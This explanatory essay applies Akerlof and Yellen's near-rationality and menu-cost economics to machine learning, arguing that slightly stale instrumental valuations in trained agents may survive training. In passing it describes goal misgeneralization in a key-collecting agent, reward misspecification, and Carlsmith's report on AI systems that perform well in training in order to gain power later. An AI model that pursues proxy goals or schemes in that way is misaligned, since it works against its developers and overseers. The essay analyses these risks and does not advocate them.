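# Near-rationality and second-order losses: why slightly outdated valuations may go uncorrected

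## Stale valuations and the cost of small errors

Behaviour is near-rational when it falls short of the best available but leaves the agent almost no worse off. A decision rule close to the best one loses little, because the loss grows with the square of the error. The idea comes from economics, where George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used it in 1985 to explain why firms leave prices and wages unchanged after a shock, with large effects on the economy. The same reasoning may apply to machine learning, where a trained agent can keep pursuing something that has lost much of its use. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes where keys were scarce. It kept gathering keys in mazes where they were plentiful, though only opening chests earned it any reward.

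Animals can also act on outdated valuations. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) starts from the standard experiment, in which an animal learns to work for a food. The experimenter then makes the animal stop wanting the food, either by pairing it with something unpleasant or by letting the animal eat its fill, and tests whether the animal still works when no food arrives. After moderate training the animal works less, but after very long training it keeps working even though it no longer wants the food. *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review by Dolan and Dayan (2013), reports that people do the same after enough practice.

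A valuation here is the worth that a decision-maker assigns to an option, object or state when choosing. A valuation is stale if it was right when the decision-maker formed it but has stayed the same since circumstances changed. For example, a key in the scarce-key mazes was worth roughly as much as the chest it would open, but a spare key is worth nothing in a maze with more keys than chests.

The key had instrumental value, meaning that it was valuable only as a means to something else. Terminal value is the value something has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) draws much the same distinction by asking "why?" until there is no further answer. In its example, helping people is good because it meets their needs, which is good because it pleases them, and their being pleased is perhaps just good. Philosophers mostly ask which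 things deserve to be at the end of that chain. For an agent in a maze, the terms only describe how its choices relate to one another.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, makes a similar distinction. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) separates a state's reward, which the agent collects for being there, from its value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it acts as well as possible. A key that opens chests carries no reward but has a good deal of value. That value depends on facts such as how many chests remain, so an agent's valuation of keys can go out of date. An agent with an outdated valuation can look the same from the outside as one that treats keys as ends in themselves, but a change in the number of chests gives the second agent no reason to stop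 collecting them.

### Why agents store valuations at all

An agent that worked out the value of everything from scratch each time would never hold a stale valuation, but it would get very little done. To value a key, it would have to imagine picking the key up, then every route it might take next and every choice along each route, with the number of possible futures multiplying at each step. Dolan and Dayan describe the usual alternative as replacing computation with memory, so that the agent keeps and consults a running estimate of how much reward an action has brought in the long run. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, explain that these stored estimates spare the agent a demanding search but mislead it when its goals or the later consequences of its actions change.

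A simple rule for keeping such an estimate, which Kahn and Daw use in modelling how people choose between options with hidden odds, is

V ← (1 − α)V + αR

where V is the stored worth of an option, R is the reward it has just paid and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose V stands at 1, α is 0.1, and the option stops paying. One try brings V down to 0.9, and ten tries bring it to about 0.35. With no tries at all it stays at 1. Spoiling a rat's food away from the lever therefore leaves the stored worth of pressing untouched, however much the animal now dislikes the food.

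Chess gives a fair idea of how much search stored valuations save and how much playing strength is lost by relying on them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the worth of some 15 billion moves by searching ahead, and trained neural networks to predict those estimates directly. Their largest network plays without explicit search, taking the move with the highest predicted worth. It reached a rating of 2299 in a tournament among programs, where Stockfish, searching for 50 milliseconds per move considered, reached 2711. The comparison is cleaner within one program. Leela Chess Zero scored 2418 using its stored position values alone and 2858 when its network was backed up by a search of 400 simulations. With a gap that wide, the searching version should take more than nine points in ten against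 the other. Even so, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, report that networks choosing moves from a single pass, with no lookahead, now play at master strength. Because the rules of chess don't change, the rating gap reflects only the roughness of stored valuations. An agent in a changing world also loses something because its valuations go out of date.

In Keramati and colleagues' model, an agent plans only when it expects to gain more from planning than the reward it forgoes by taking the time to do so. The forgone reward is the planning time multiplied by the reward the agent earns per unit of time, so an agent that earns 2 units a second and needs half a second to plan must expect to gain more than 1 unit. Planning is useful only if it would change the choice, either by lowering the estimated value of the favourite below that of another option or by raising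 another option above the favourite. If the expected gain is below the break-even point, the agent uses the stored value. This break-even point is an adjustment threshold, the size of loss below which a decision-maker leaves a rule unchanged.

People seem to follow something like this policy. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied more than 12 million online chess games and found that players thought longer in positions where an engine's deep search improved most on its shallow one. The pattern was stronger among better players.

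The model's agent estimates the benefit of thinking from its stored valuations, since finding the true benefit would require the planning that the estimate is meant to avoid. Long training makes the stored valuations confident, which implies that planning would bring little benefit. The overtrained rat in the model therefore keeps pressing because its estimate of the loss is small, regardless of the actual loss. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, call the resulting mistakes slips of action and treat them as one of the drawbacks of saving computation.

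### The second-order loss

The economists' point concerns cases where the loss really is small. Suppose a decision-maker picks a number x, such as a price, or the share of its time that an agent spends gathering keys. The payoff f(x) is smooth and highest at x*. The top of a smooth hill is level, so the slope of the payoff there, f′(x*), is zero. For a small error d, calculus gives the approximation

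f(x* + d) ≈ f(x*) + f′(x*)·d + ½f″(x*)·d²

The middle term vanishes because the slope is zero. Now write k for −f″(x*). This is the curvature, or how sharply the payoff falls as the choice moves away from the best one. What remains is

loss ≈ ½kd²

With k = 2, an error of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.01, an error of 0.2 causes a loss of 0.04, and an error of 1 causes a loss of 1. The last error is ten times the first, and its loss is a hundred times as large. A loss like this, proportional to the square of a small error, is called a second-order loss.

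Small errors cause little loss only near the optimum. If the loss is the square of the error, someone who is already off by 1 and errs by another 0.1 loses a further 0.21, which is twenty-one times the loss from the same error at the optimum.

The second-order loss is the loss to the person choosing. Suppose that each unit of x above x* also makes a bystander lose 1, a first-order loss that is proportional to the error. At an error of 0.1, the chooser loses 0.01 and the bystander loses 0.1. At an error of 0.01, the chooser loses 0.0001 and the bystander loses 0.01, which is a hundred times more. As the error shrinks, the chooser's own reason to correct it shrinks much faster than the harm to the bystander.

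A choice becomes stale when circumstances change which choice is best and it isn't updated. The envelope theorem states that, to first order, a small change in circumstances alters the best attainable payoff only through its direct effect, not through any readjustment of the choice. Suppose circumstances are described by a number a, and the payoff from choosing x is 5a − (x − a)², so that the best x always equals a. If a rises from 0 to 0.1, someone who moves x to match gains 0.5, while someone who leaves x at 0 gains 0.49. The difference of 0.01 is the second-order loss, and it is easy to miss because the payoff rises even for the person who doesn't adjust.

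The formula doesn't automatically apply to valuations, because d is an error in what an agent does, while a stale valuation is an error in what it thinks something is worth. If the agent's actions change smoothly with its valuations, a small valuation error causes a small error in action, and the formula still applies. But an agent that must either fetch a key or leave it will act the same way across a range of wrong valuations, then switch all at once.

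Marklund and colleagues built an example in which the switch is disastrous. An agent spends most of its time in a waiting state that gives no reward. It occasionally moves to a stepping stone, where it receives a reward of −1 for each step it stays. From there it can move to a goal that gives a large reward and returns it to the waiting state. If the large reward is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, an agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

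Suppose the agent maximises a reward function that gives the stone the wrong value. If the function assigns it 0.9 instead of −1, going round still yields more and the agent behaves perfectly. If it assigns 1, standing on the stone for ever yields 1 a step by the faulty measure, just above the 101 every 102 steps from going round. The agent then stays on the stone, and its true reward falls to −1 a step, the lowest possible in this world. Increasing the error from 1.9 to 2 therefore takes the agent from perfect behaviour to the worst possible, even though both errors are small beside the goal's reward of 100. The error here is in the reward function and not in an outdated valuation, so the example is no direct evidence about staleness. It does show that "small errors do little harm" is a claim about smooth choices, and that an agent's choices may not be smooth even when its valuations are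 only slightly wrong.

### Training and the open question

A policy is the rule by which a trained agent chooses actions in each situation. In current systems, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeats a loop in which the agent acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters. The algorithm calculates the gradient, which is the direction and steepness with which the training objective changes as the parameters change, and moves the parameters a small step along it. In the form that Miłosz and colleagues describe, each step makes an action the agent has just tried more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. The adjustment is larger when the result differed more from what was expected. Training pressure is the push that these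 steps exert on a given feature of the model, such as its tendency to head for keys. That tendency may be a proxy, meaning that the agent pursues something that accompanied reward in training instead of what earned the reward.

Suppose an agent in training has learned an instrumental valuation that was right at first but is now slightly out of date. Will more training correct it, or will the error persist until circumstances change and it causes large losses?

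One possible explanation is that a slightly stale valuation reduces reward so little that training exerts almost no pressure to correct it, just as a firm has almost no reason to reprint a slightly outdated price list. This is an inference from Akerlof and Yellen's argument, which nobody appears to have applied directly to training. It depends on whether anything in training acts as an adjustment threshold, the point below which correcting an error is not worthwhile.

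An obvious objection is that a manager has to decide whether a small error is worth correcting, whereas a gradient-based algorithm adjusts all the parameters at every step anyway, so correcting one more error takes no extra computation. Even a small gradient should then remove the error over enough steps.

Alternatively, stale valuations may persist because training can correct only errors that affect the training score, whatever losses they cause later. Miłosz and colleagues point out that once the probability of a move has fallen to zero, the agent never tries it or receives its reward, so no gradient can raise that probability again, even if the move would have won the game. The key-gathering agent is a starker case, since its training ended before keys became plentiful. If this account is right, a stale valuation that causes large losses can last as long as one that causes small losses.

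## The economists' case: cheap inertia with large effects

Akerlof and Yellen began with the puzzle of why changes in the money supply affect output and employment. *Behavioral Macroeconomics and Macroeconomic Behavior* (Akerlof 2001) cites evidence that central banks do influence both. The New Classical economists, whose theories became standard in the 1970s, held instead that firms and workers who see a change in the money supply coming should adjust prices and wages at once and leave output where it was. They reasoned that if the quantity of money doubles and every price and wage doubles with it, nobody is richer or poorer than before, and no firm has a reason to produce more.

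Older Keynesian models explained that evidence by assuming that wages and prices change slowly. New Classical economists objected that this slowness costs firms and workers money, so they have good reason to adjust faster. Akerlof and Yellen accepted that slow firms were making a mistake and calculated how much it cost them.

### A money shock, step by step

*A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia*, the first of their two 1985 papers, describes an economy of many firms that each sell their own version of a product. A firm that raises its price loses only some of its customers, so it can choose its price. How many it loses depends on the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 3, a firm that raises its price by 1% sells about 3% less if other firms keep their prices unchanged. Each firm's sales also rise and fall with the real quantity of money, the quantity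 of money divided by the average price.

Firms in the model also choose wages. Workers put in more effort when they are paid more, so a firm picks the wage that minimizes its cost per unit of effort. This "efficiency wage" is higher than the wage at which everyone looking for work would find it, so some people are always unemployed, and a firm that wants to expand can hire them without raising pay.

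Every firm starts with its best price and wage. Then the money supply rises by a small percentage. Some firms follow a rule of thumb and keep their old price and wage, hiring as many workers as they need to meet demand. The others recalculate their best price and wage, taking the inert firms' behaviour into account.

Suppose that the elasticity of demand is 3, that half the firms are inert, and that 1% more labour yields 0.5% more output. Solving the model for a small shock gives these responses to each 1% rise in money:

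| | Adjusting firms | Inert firms |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +0.4% | 0 |
| Wage | +0.2% | 0 |
| Sales | +0.2% | +1.4% |
| Employment | +0.4% | +3.0% |

The adjusting firms raise their prices by much less than 1%. Their wages follow the average price, and the inert firms hold the average price down, so the adjusting firms' costs barely rise. The average price rises by 0.2%, the real quantity of money by 0.8% and total employment by 1.7%. If every firm had adjusted, all prices and wages would have risen by 1% and employment would have stayed the same.

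For each 1% of extra money, then, an inert firm's price ends up 0.4% below the best one. To turn this into a loss of profit we need the curvature, which in this model, measured as a share of profit, is

k = h(h − 1)/s

where h is the elasticity of demand and s is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%. Here k is 12, so the loss ½kd² is 6d². It takes about 2.9% more money to raise employment by 5%. That leaves an inert firm's price about 1.15% too low, which costs the firm about 0.08% of its profit.

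Akerlof and Yellen's table, which also counts the small loss from the outdated wage, shows a loss of 0.080% for a 5% change in employment and 0.306% for a 10% change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the loss. For a firm that makes $1 million a year, these losses would be $800 and $3,060.

Some losses are larger, up to 5.05% of profit in the table. The approximation above gives a loss of about that size for a 10% change in employment when the elasticity of demand is 100, s is 0.75 and a quarter of the firms are inert. The curvature is then 13,200, so a price less than 0.3% too low costs a firm a twentieth of its profit. When customers switch this readily, the market is almost perfectly competitive, and near-rationality does not justify inertia well.

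### Why employment moves when profit hardly does

If m is the size of the money shock, G(m) is the profit that an inert firm forgoes by not adjusting. With no shock there is nothing to forgo, so G(0) = 0. The slope G′(0) is also zero, by the envelope theorem. A rise in money changes profits in proportion to m, but it does so for inert and adjusting firms alike. The adjusters' only advantage is that they have changed their own price and wage, and near the profit maximum a small change gains almost nothing. Employment isn't at a maximum when the shock arrives, so it responds roughly in proportion to m, rising by 1.7% for the first 1% of money and by about as much for the next.

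The large effect depends on no single firm setting the average price. Each inert firm's price is slightly wrong, and because the errors are all in the same direction, the average price and the real quantity of money, on which every firm's sales depend, are wrong by a similar proportion. One inert firm among thousands would have almost no effect, and if half the inert firms had priced too high and half too low, their errors would mostly have cancelled.

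The argument also doesn't explain why firms keep the old price rather than choose another, since any price within 1% of the best loses just as little profit. The small loss only allows the habit to survive. Akerlof and Yellen simply assume the rule of thumb. In the 2001 lecture, Akerlof defends it with the psychological claim that people decide using simplified pictures of their situation, which leave out whatever has little effect on the result.

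### Who bears the large loss

A first-order change in employment does not necessarily cause first-order harm. In their second 1985 paper, *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?*, Akerlof and Yellen found that small errors do first-order damage to welfare when the economy already has a distortion, such as a tax or a monopoly, that keeps prices from matching costs.

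Suppose people buy 10,000 units of something at $10 each, and other people's inertia makes sales fall by 1%. If each unit also costs $10 to make, society loses nothing on the first lost sale, because the buyer valued the unit at just what it cost to make. It loses a little on the hundredth. With an elasticity of demand of 2, the total loss is about $2.50, and it is second-order. If instead each unit costs $8 to make and the other $2 is tax, society loses about $2 on every lost sale, including the first, and the total loss is about $200. If sales fall by half as much, the loss is about 60 cents in the first market and $100 in the second.

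A firm with market power always charges more than its costs, which is itself a distortion. Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, worked out the consequences for a single monopolist that sets its price in advance, based on a forecast of demand. If demand turns out lower than forecast, the firm can cut the price, but it must pay a "menu cost", such as the expense of printing a new catalogue and telling the sales staff. The firm makes the cut if the extra profit exceeds the menu cost. The cut benefits society whenever the extra profit and the customers' gain together exceed the menu cost, which is a much easier condition to meet.

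For an unexpected fall in demand of 1%, Mankiw found that society gains 23 times as much as the firm from a price cut if the elasticity of demand is 10, and over 200 times as much if it is 2. In Mankiw's set-up the ratio is roughly

social gain ÷ private gain ≈ 2 / ((h − 1)d)

where d is the proportion by which the price is too high. Take a firm with $1 million of revenue and an elasticity of 2. A price 1% too high costs the firm about $50 and costs society about $10,000. If new catalogues cost $60, the firm sensibly keeps the old ones. The ratio grows without limit as the shock shrinks, which makes very small shocks a misleading guide, so Mankiw chose 1% because it is a realistic size. The estimates Mankiw cites put the standard deviation of American monetary shocks after the war at 1.4% in annual data and 0.5% in quarterly data.

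After a rise in demand, by contrast, inertia leaves the firm's price too low for its own good but closer to cost, and customers gain more than the firm loses. Mankiw proves that an expansion lowers welfare by no more than the menu cost and may well raise it, whereas a contraction always lowers welfare and can do so by far more than the menu cost. Inertia that costs a firm little therefore does its damage when it worsens an existing distortion, and it can be a benefit when it reduces one.

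A firm that cuts its price also lowers the average price a little, which makes everybody's money worth more and raises demand for other firms' products. No single firm takes this effect into account. Blanchard and Kiyotaki (1985) call it an aggregate demand externality and show that it can make small menu costs lead to large changes in output and welfare. Ball and Romer (1987), in *Are Prices Too Sticky?*, make the same point in terms of risk. They show that one firm's rigid price makes total demand more variable, which hurts all the other firms, and that this harm can be arbitrarily large relative to what the rigidity costs the firm itself.

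### How wrong a price can get before anyone changes it

Akerlof and Yellen's inert firms don't weigh anything up, while Mankiw's firm compares a gain with a cost. That comparison gives a simple rule for when a decision-maker will leave an error alone. Suppose that changing the decision costs a fixed amount F, however large or small the change. Correcting an error of size d gains ½kd², so it is worth doing only if ½kd² > F, or

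d > √(2F/k)

The right-hand side is the adjustment threshold, expressed as an error instead of a loss.

Because of the square root, the range of tolerated errors is wide even when F is tiny. With the curvature of 12 from Akerlof and Yellen's example, a firm facing a cost of 0.1% of profit leaves any price within about 1.3% of the best one unchanged. If the cost is a hundred times smaller, at 0.001% of profit, the firm still tolerates errors of up to 0.13%, only ten times less. Greater curvature narrows the range by the same square-root rule, so payoffs have to be four times as sharply curved to halve it. The decision-maker corrects every error only if F is exactly zero.

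The rule also assumes that F and the loss cover the same period. A firm pays for a new catalogue once but loses profit in every period that the price stays wrong. If it expects the error to last for T periods, and ignores interest, the threshold falls to √(2F/(kT)), so the largest error worth ignoring is half as large if it would last four years rather than one. Nath and Stretcher (2005) make this objection by extending Mankiw's model to several periods. They find that if firms see a change in demand as permanent, it may take relatively large menu costs to stop them from adjusting. Mankiw notes in a footnote that he leaves this question out. The objection has less force for a firm that will revise its prices in a few months anyway.

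A harder problem is that the best price may move much further than it does in Akerlof and Yellen's example, where a 3% change in the money supply moves it by only 1.2%, mainly because efficiency wages keep real pay steady. Suppose instead that wages adjust until everyone who wants work at the going wage has it, and that people hardly change how much they work when their pay changes, so that real pay has to fall by about 10% to reduce employment by 1%. If the money supply falls by 3% and all firms keep their prices, employment also falls by 3% and real wages drop by about a quarter. For a firm with an elasticity of demand of 5 and output proportional to labour, the best price also drops by about a quarter, and by keeping its old price the firm forgoes roughly a quarter of its revenue, which is more than a new catalogue would cost.

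In *Real Rigidities and the Non-Neutrality of Money* (1990), Ball and Romer argue that small costs of changing prices produce only small real effects by themselves. Large effects also require "real rigidity", meaning that firms have little desire to change their prices relative to other firms' prices even when demand shifts considerably. Efficiency wages are one source of this rigidity. Akerlof and Yellen's result therefore depends heavily on what looks like a side assumption, that firms pay efficiency wages, because this keeps the private loss small while employment changes a lot.

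### Errors that average out, and households that spend what they earn

The analysis so far covers a single shock. A firm that follows a rule of thumb for years will face many shocks, and in some periods the rule may cost it more than a second-order amount. For this case, Jones and Stock (1987), in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, proposed a looser standard, under which a policy is "stochastically near rational" if its expected loss is second order in the standard deviation of the shocks.

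Their example is a firm that pays the same real wage in good times and bad and hires whoever it needs to meet demand. In any one period, the difference between its profit and the profit from hiring optimally includes a term proportional to that period's shock. That term averages zero because the shocks do, so the average difference comes only from the squared terms. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 2%, those terms are on the scale of 0.02 squared, or 0.0004.

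This works only for shocks that come and go. If demand falls and stays low, the proportional terms all have the same sign and don't cancel. So a rule that was near-rational on average under the conditions in which it was adopted can still cause large losses after a lasting change, which is the case that matters for stale valuations.

Jones and Stock also asked whether Akerlof and Yellen's result depended on market power and efficiency wages. They modelled a competitive economy with neither, in which some firms maximise profit and others expand and contract with demand. The firms that follow demand lose only a second-order amount of profit, yet output and employment still change in proportion to the shock.

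For the version with repeated shocks, they assumed that the rule-following firms employ half the workforce and pay more than the others. In real recessions, output falls proportionally more than employment, a regularity known as Okun's law. In the model, the standard deviation of output is between 1.22 and 3.87 times that of employment. The lowest figure comes from a 20% pay gap, and the highest from a 100% gap combined with workers who respond less to pay. When demand falls, some people stop working and others move from better-paid, more productive jobs to worse ones, so output falls more than employment.

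Their guess about welfare fits Akerlof and Yellen's second paper. They expect stabilising demand to bring second-order gains in the simple competitive model, which has no externalities, but possibly first-order gains in the model with a lasting pay gap, which is a distortion.

Households also lose little by following simple rules. In the standard theory of consumption, a household spends according to what it expects to earn over its lifetime, saving in good quarters and drawing on its savings in bad ones. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated what a household loses by instead spending exactly its income each quarter. The loss typically ranged from less than 10 cents to $1 a quarter.

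The loss is again small because, if the household has spread its spending well, moving a dollar from one quarter to another makes almost no difference. For a household with a moderate dislike of risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1), the loss is about half the square of the proportional error, times its spending. On spending of $3,000 a quarter, an error of 1% costs 15 cents, but an error of 10% costs $15, so the loss is negligible only when errors are small. Cochrane's figures are for the environments that tests on national data assume, and national income varies much less from quarter to quarter than a single household's income.

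Economists had rejected the theory because actual consumption departed from it, but many of the departures would have cost people only a few cents. Cochrane proposed treating the range of behaviour with trivial costs as an "economic standard error" around the theory's predictions. Inside that range, theories that assume optimal behaviour can't predict what people will do, because they leave out small costs that real people face. An agent's good results are also weak evidence of which rule it is following, since many different rules give nearly the same results.

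### Whether the adjusting firms undo the inertia

In Jones and Stock's competitive economy, if half the firms fail to react to a shock, the other half partly make up for it by reacting more strongly. When demand rises, the rule-following firms hire more people and drive up the wage, so the maximising firms hire fewer. Total employment still rises because the higher wage draws more people into work.

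In Akerlof and Yellen's model the adjusters' reaction depends on how their best price is related to everyone else's. For small shocks,

adjuster's price change = r × (change in money) + (1 − r) × (change in average price)

With the numbers used earlier, r is 0.25, so the adjusters put three times as much weight on other firms' prices as on money. Prices are then strategic complements: the more other firms raise their prices, the more a firm wants to raise its own. If r were above 1, prices would be strategic substitutes, and the adjusters would raise their prices further because the inert firms had not raised theirs. The table shows what happens when money rises by 1% and half the firms are inert.

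| r | Adjusters' prices | Average price | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.4% | +0.2% | +0.8% |
| 1 | +1.0% | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| 4 | +1.6% | +0.8% | +0.2% |

Under strong substitution, then, the adjusters offset most of the inertia's effect. In the bottom row, the inert firms' prices are also 1.6% from the best price instead of 0.4%, so at the same curvature their loss is sixteen times as large. The conditions that make the wider effect small therefore also give inert firms more reason to adjust their prices.

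Laboratory evidence supports this. Akerlof describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran (2001) in which people set prices for payoffs taken from a near-rational model. When the experimenters reduced the money supply, output fell considerably, provided the payoffs were in nominal terms, meaning money whose buying power had changed. Participants were reluctant to cut their own prices, acting as if they expected the change in money to fool others. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008), a later paper by Fehr and Tyran, reports what happened when they varied the strategic setting. Prices reached the new equilibrium very quickly when they were strategic substitutes, but adjusted slowly, with fairly large real effects, when they were complements. A few people who stick to old numbers can thus hold back many who would otherwise adjust, but only in a setting that rewards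 moving together.

Maximising agents may try to profit from inert ones, but this doesn't reliably correct the errors and can be a separate source of waste. In the model in *Small Deviations from Maximizing Behavior in a Simple Dynamic Model* (Wolinsky 1993), maximising agents make special efforts to gain at the expense of those who don't maximise. When it is easy to trade and to look for better deals, these efforts turn small deviations into substantial changes in the market. If new traders can enter freely, their entry dampens the effect on prices, but the loss of efficiency is still first order, whereas a standard static model would predict a second-order loss.

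### Sticky prices in a flexible economy

The most awkward objection is based on the threshold rule itself. *Menu Costs and the Neutrality of Money* (Caplin and Spulber, 1987) describes an economy in which every firm keeps its price fixed until that price is too far out of date, yet the average price follows the quantity of money exactly.

Suppose ten firms each wait until their price is 10% below the best one, then raise it by 10%. Their prices are always evenly spread, so one firm is 1% behind, the next 2%, and so on up to the last, which is about to adjust. If the money supply now rises by 1%, nine firms do nothing and the tenth raises its price by 10%. The average price rises by 1%, as much as the money supply, so output doesn't change. The inertia of the other nine firms has no effect on output because the firm that adjusts is the one furthest behind.

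Economists call this a selection effect. Akerlof and Yellen's model excludes it by fixing in advance which firms are inert, so a firm's inertia doesn't depend on how wrong its price is. Mankiw's excludes it by starting the firm at its best price. Fixed costs supply the missing reason for inertia, but they also ensure that the firms furthest from their best prices adjust first, and those adjustments do the most to correct the average price.

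Caplin and Spulber's economy is a special case because it needs firms to be evenly spread and money to keep rising. If all ten firms had started at their best price, a 1% rise in money would have moved none of them. Golosov and Lucas (2007), in *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves*, judged the example too unrealistic to fit to data, so they built a menu-cost model that they could fit. In the American price data they used, inflation averaged about 2.5% a year and 22% of prices changed each month, yet the average price increase was 9.5%. At that rate of inflation, a price would take nearly four years to fall 9.5% behind, but the average price lasted less than five months. Most price changes must therefore have reasons particular to the firm or the product. A firm already changing its price for such a reason can also adjust for the change in money at no extra cost. Monetary shocks did not have large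 or lasting effects on output in any of Golosov and Lucas's simulations.

Nakamura and Steinsson, in *Monetary Non-Neutrality in a Multi-Sector Menu Cost Model*, recovered a good part of the effect by adding two realistic features. Sectors differ in how often they change their prices, and firms buy inputs from one another. The second feature alone triples the effect of money on output, and the model still matches the large average size of price changes. Mankiw had predicted a similar effect in 1985. If a supplier doesn't cut its price when demand falls, its customers' costs don't fall either, so they have less reason to cut their own prices. With both features, shocks to money and spending account for roughly 23% of the American business cycle in the model.

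Other economists avoid the selection effect with models in which a firm whose price is badly wrong is no more likely to adjust it than one whose price is nearly right, which lets errors add up across the economy. In a model by John Taylor, half of all firms set a price in each period and keep it for two periods. In one by Guillermo Calvo, firms reset their prices at random intervals. New Classical critics object that no profit-maximising firm would behave like this. Akerlof agrees, but answers that the behaviour is near-rational, because it enlarges the swings of the business cycle in proportion to the typical shock, while the firms lose only in proportion to the shock squared.

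None of this work contradicts the first half of Akerlof and Yellen's argument, that someone who narrowly misses the best choice loses very little. The size of the wider effect is now an empirical question, and 23% of the business cycle, though not trivial, is much less than the early papers might have led a reader to expect.

Hassan and Mertens (2011), in *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment*, extend the argument from prices and wages to the stock market. In their model, households make small, correlated errors in forecasting productivity. Each household loses little from its own errors, but trading amplifies the shared part until share prices become much less informative. Returns become more volatile, people become warier of holding shares, and the economy ends up with the wrong amount of capital, causing a first-order loss of consumption.

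## The case that training leaves slightly outdated values in place

In Akerlof and Yellen's example, an inert firm stays in business because its slightly wrong price costs it less than a thousandth of its profit. A slightly wrong valuation in an AI model may survive training for the same reason, if training selects only weakly for the last bit of reward. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, uses "slack" to mean how much underperformance a training process allows. A low-slack process resembles a ruthless financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind in making money, while a high-slack process resembles a firm whose staff can drink martinis at lunch and work on pet projects if they occasionally bring in some profit.

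Carlsmith's example is a model that learns to help people with science. A general drive towards curiosity would sometimes distract the model from the task and reduce its reward, so the drive is unlikely to last if slack is low but could last if slack is high. An outdated valuation could last in the same way. This is an inference, because Carlsmith's curiosity drive never quite matched the reward, whereas an outdated valuation once did.

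Slack is separate from the question of which situations training includes. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins, in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model that goes after anything gold would also earn full reward there, so even the strictest training would not correct it. Slack matters when a model collects fewer coins than it could, perhaps because it wastes time thinking first. The economists' argument needs this kind of slack, because their firms do lose a little.

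Carlsmith has no precise measure of slack and warns that the idea could be misleading. He guesses that reinforcement learning leaves more slack than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and that developers could reduce slack by training for longer and on more data.

### Why flat directions correct slowly

Take a single valuation and let d be its distance from the best value. Suppose that this error adds ½hd² to the training loss, the quantity that the algorithm reduces. This is the familiar second-order loss, with h now standing for the curvature. The gradient is hd, and at each step the algorithm moves the valuation towards the best value by r times that amount, where r is the learning rate. So

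new error = (1 − rh) × old error

With r = 0.01 and h = 1, each step removes 1% of the error, which halves in about 69 steps. With h = 0.001, each step removes 0.001% of the error, which halves in about 69,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the first error has practically vanished, while 90% of the second remains.

The number of steps needed to halve an error doesn't depend on the error's size. With curvature h = 1, errors of 0.1 and 0.001 both halve in 69 steps. Unlike a firm with a menu cost, gradient descent has no adjustment threshold, so a small error persists only if the curvature is also low.

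Instead, the length of training limits how much of an error is corrected. In a run of T steps with learning rate r, more than half of an error survives if the curvature is below about 0.69/(rT). For 10,000 steps at r = 0.01, that threshold is about 0.007. Doubling the number of steps would halve it, which supports Carlsmith's guess that longer training reduces slack.

Low curvature can mean that a valuation seldom matters. If it affects the agent's choices in one training episode in a thousand, the curvature of the average loss is a thousandth of what it is within those episodes. An error that adds 0.5 to the loss in each episode it affects then adds only 0.0005 to the average loss. If the agent later works somewhere the valuation matters in every episode, the error adds the full 0.5 each time. This is the closest training comes to the economists' combination of a small private loss and a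 large eventual one, but it is inferred from the arithmetic and no one has measured it.

### Noise around the best value

In practice the algorithm doesn't know the exact gradient. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, estimates it from a small random batch of data, so every step includes some noise. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that at a constant learning rate the parameters first head for the optimum and then bounce around near it. For a single parameter, their result reduces to

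variance of the error ≈ r × (variance of the gradient noise) / 2h

The analysis assumes small steps, a loss that is close to quadratic near the optimum, and normally distributed noise with nearly constant variance in that region. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the predicted spread closely matched the actual one.

With r = 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, the typical error is about 0.07 if h = 1 and about 2.2 if h = 0.001. The error is about 32 times as large in the flatter direction, but the average loss is 0.0025 in both cases. The average loss is ½h times the variance of the error, and that variance is inversely proportional to h, so h cancels and leaves r × (noise variance)/4.

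That figure is rather like a menu cost. Under the earlier threshold rule, the firm tolerated errors up to √(2F/k), where F was the cost of changing the price. If F is a quarter of the learning rate times the noise variance, the same formula gives the typical error that noise leaves in a parameter. The parallel is an inference, since Mandt and colleagues were interested in using the fluctuating parameters for statistical estimates.

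The parallel is also imperfect. Noise pushes a valuation to both sides of the best value, so it makes the valuation less precise without favouring the old one. And a flat direction need not be noisy. If a valuation matters in one episode in a thousand, and only those episodes bear on it, the noise variance and the curvature both fall a thousandfold, so the typical error is no larger than if the valuation mattered in every episode. Flat directions hold larger errors only when noise comes from other sources. This often happens in reinforcement learning on language models, because the usual algorithms credit the reward for a whole answer to every word in it, including words that had nothing to do with the result.

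Cutting the learning rate r to a quarter of its value would halve the typical error from noise, but every outdated valuation would take four times as long to correct.

### A best value that keeps moving

Instrumental values are likely to change during training because they depend on what the model can already do. A language model that often makes arithmetic mistakes benefits a lot from checking every line twice. As it becomes more accurate, the second check catches fewer mistakes, so the best amount of checking falls.

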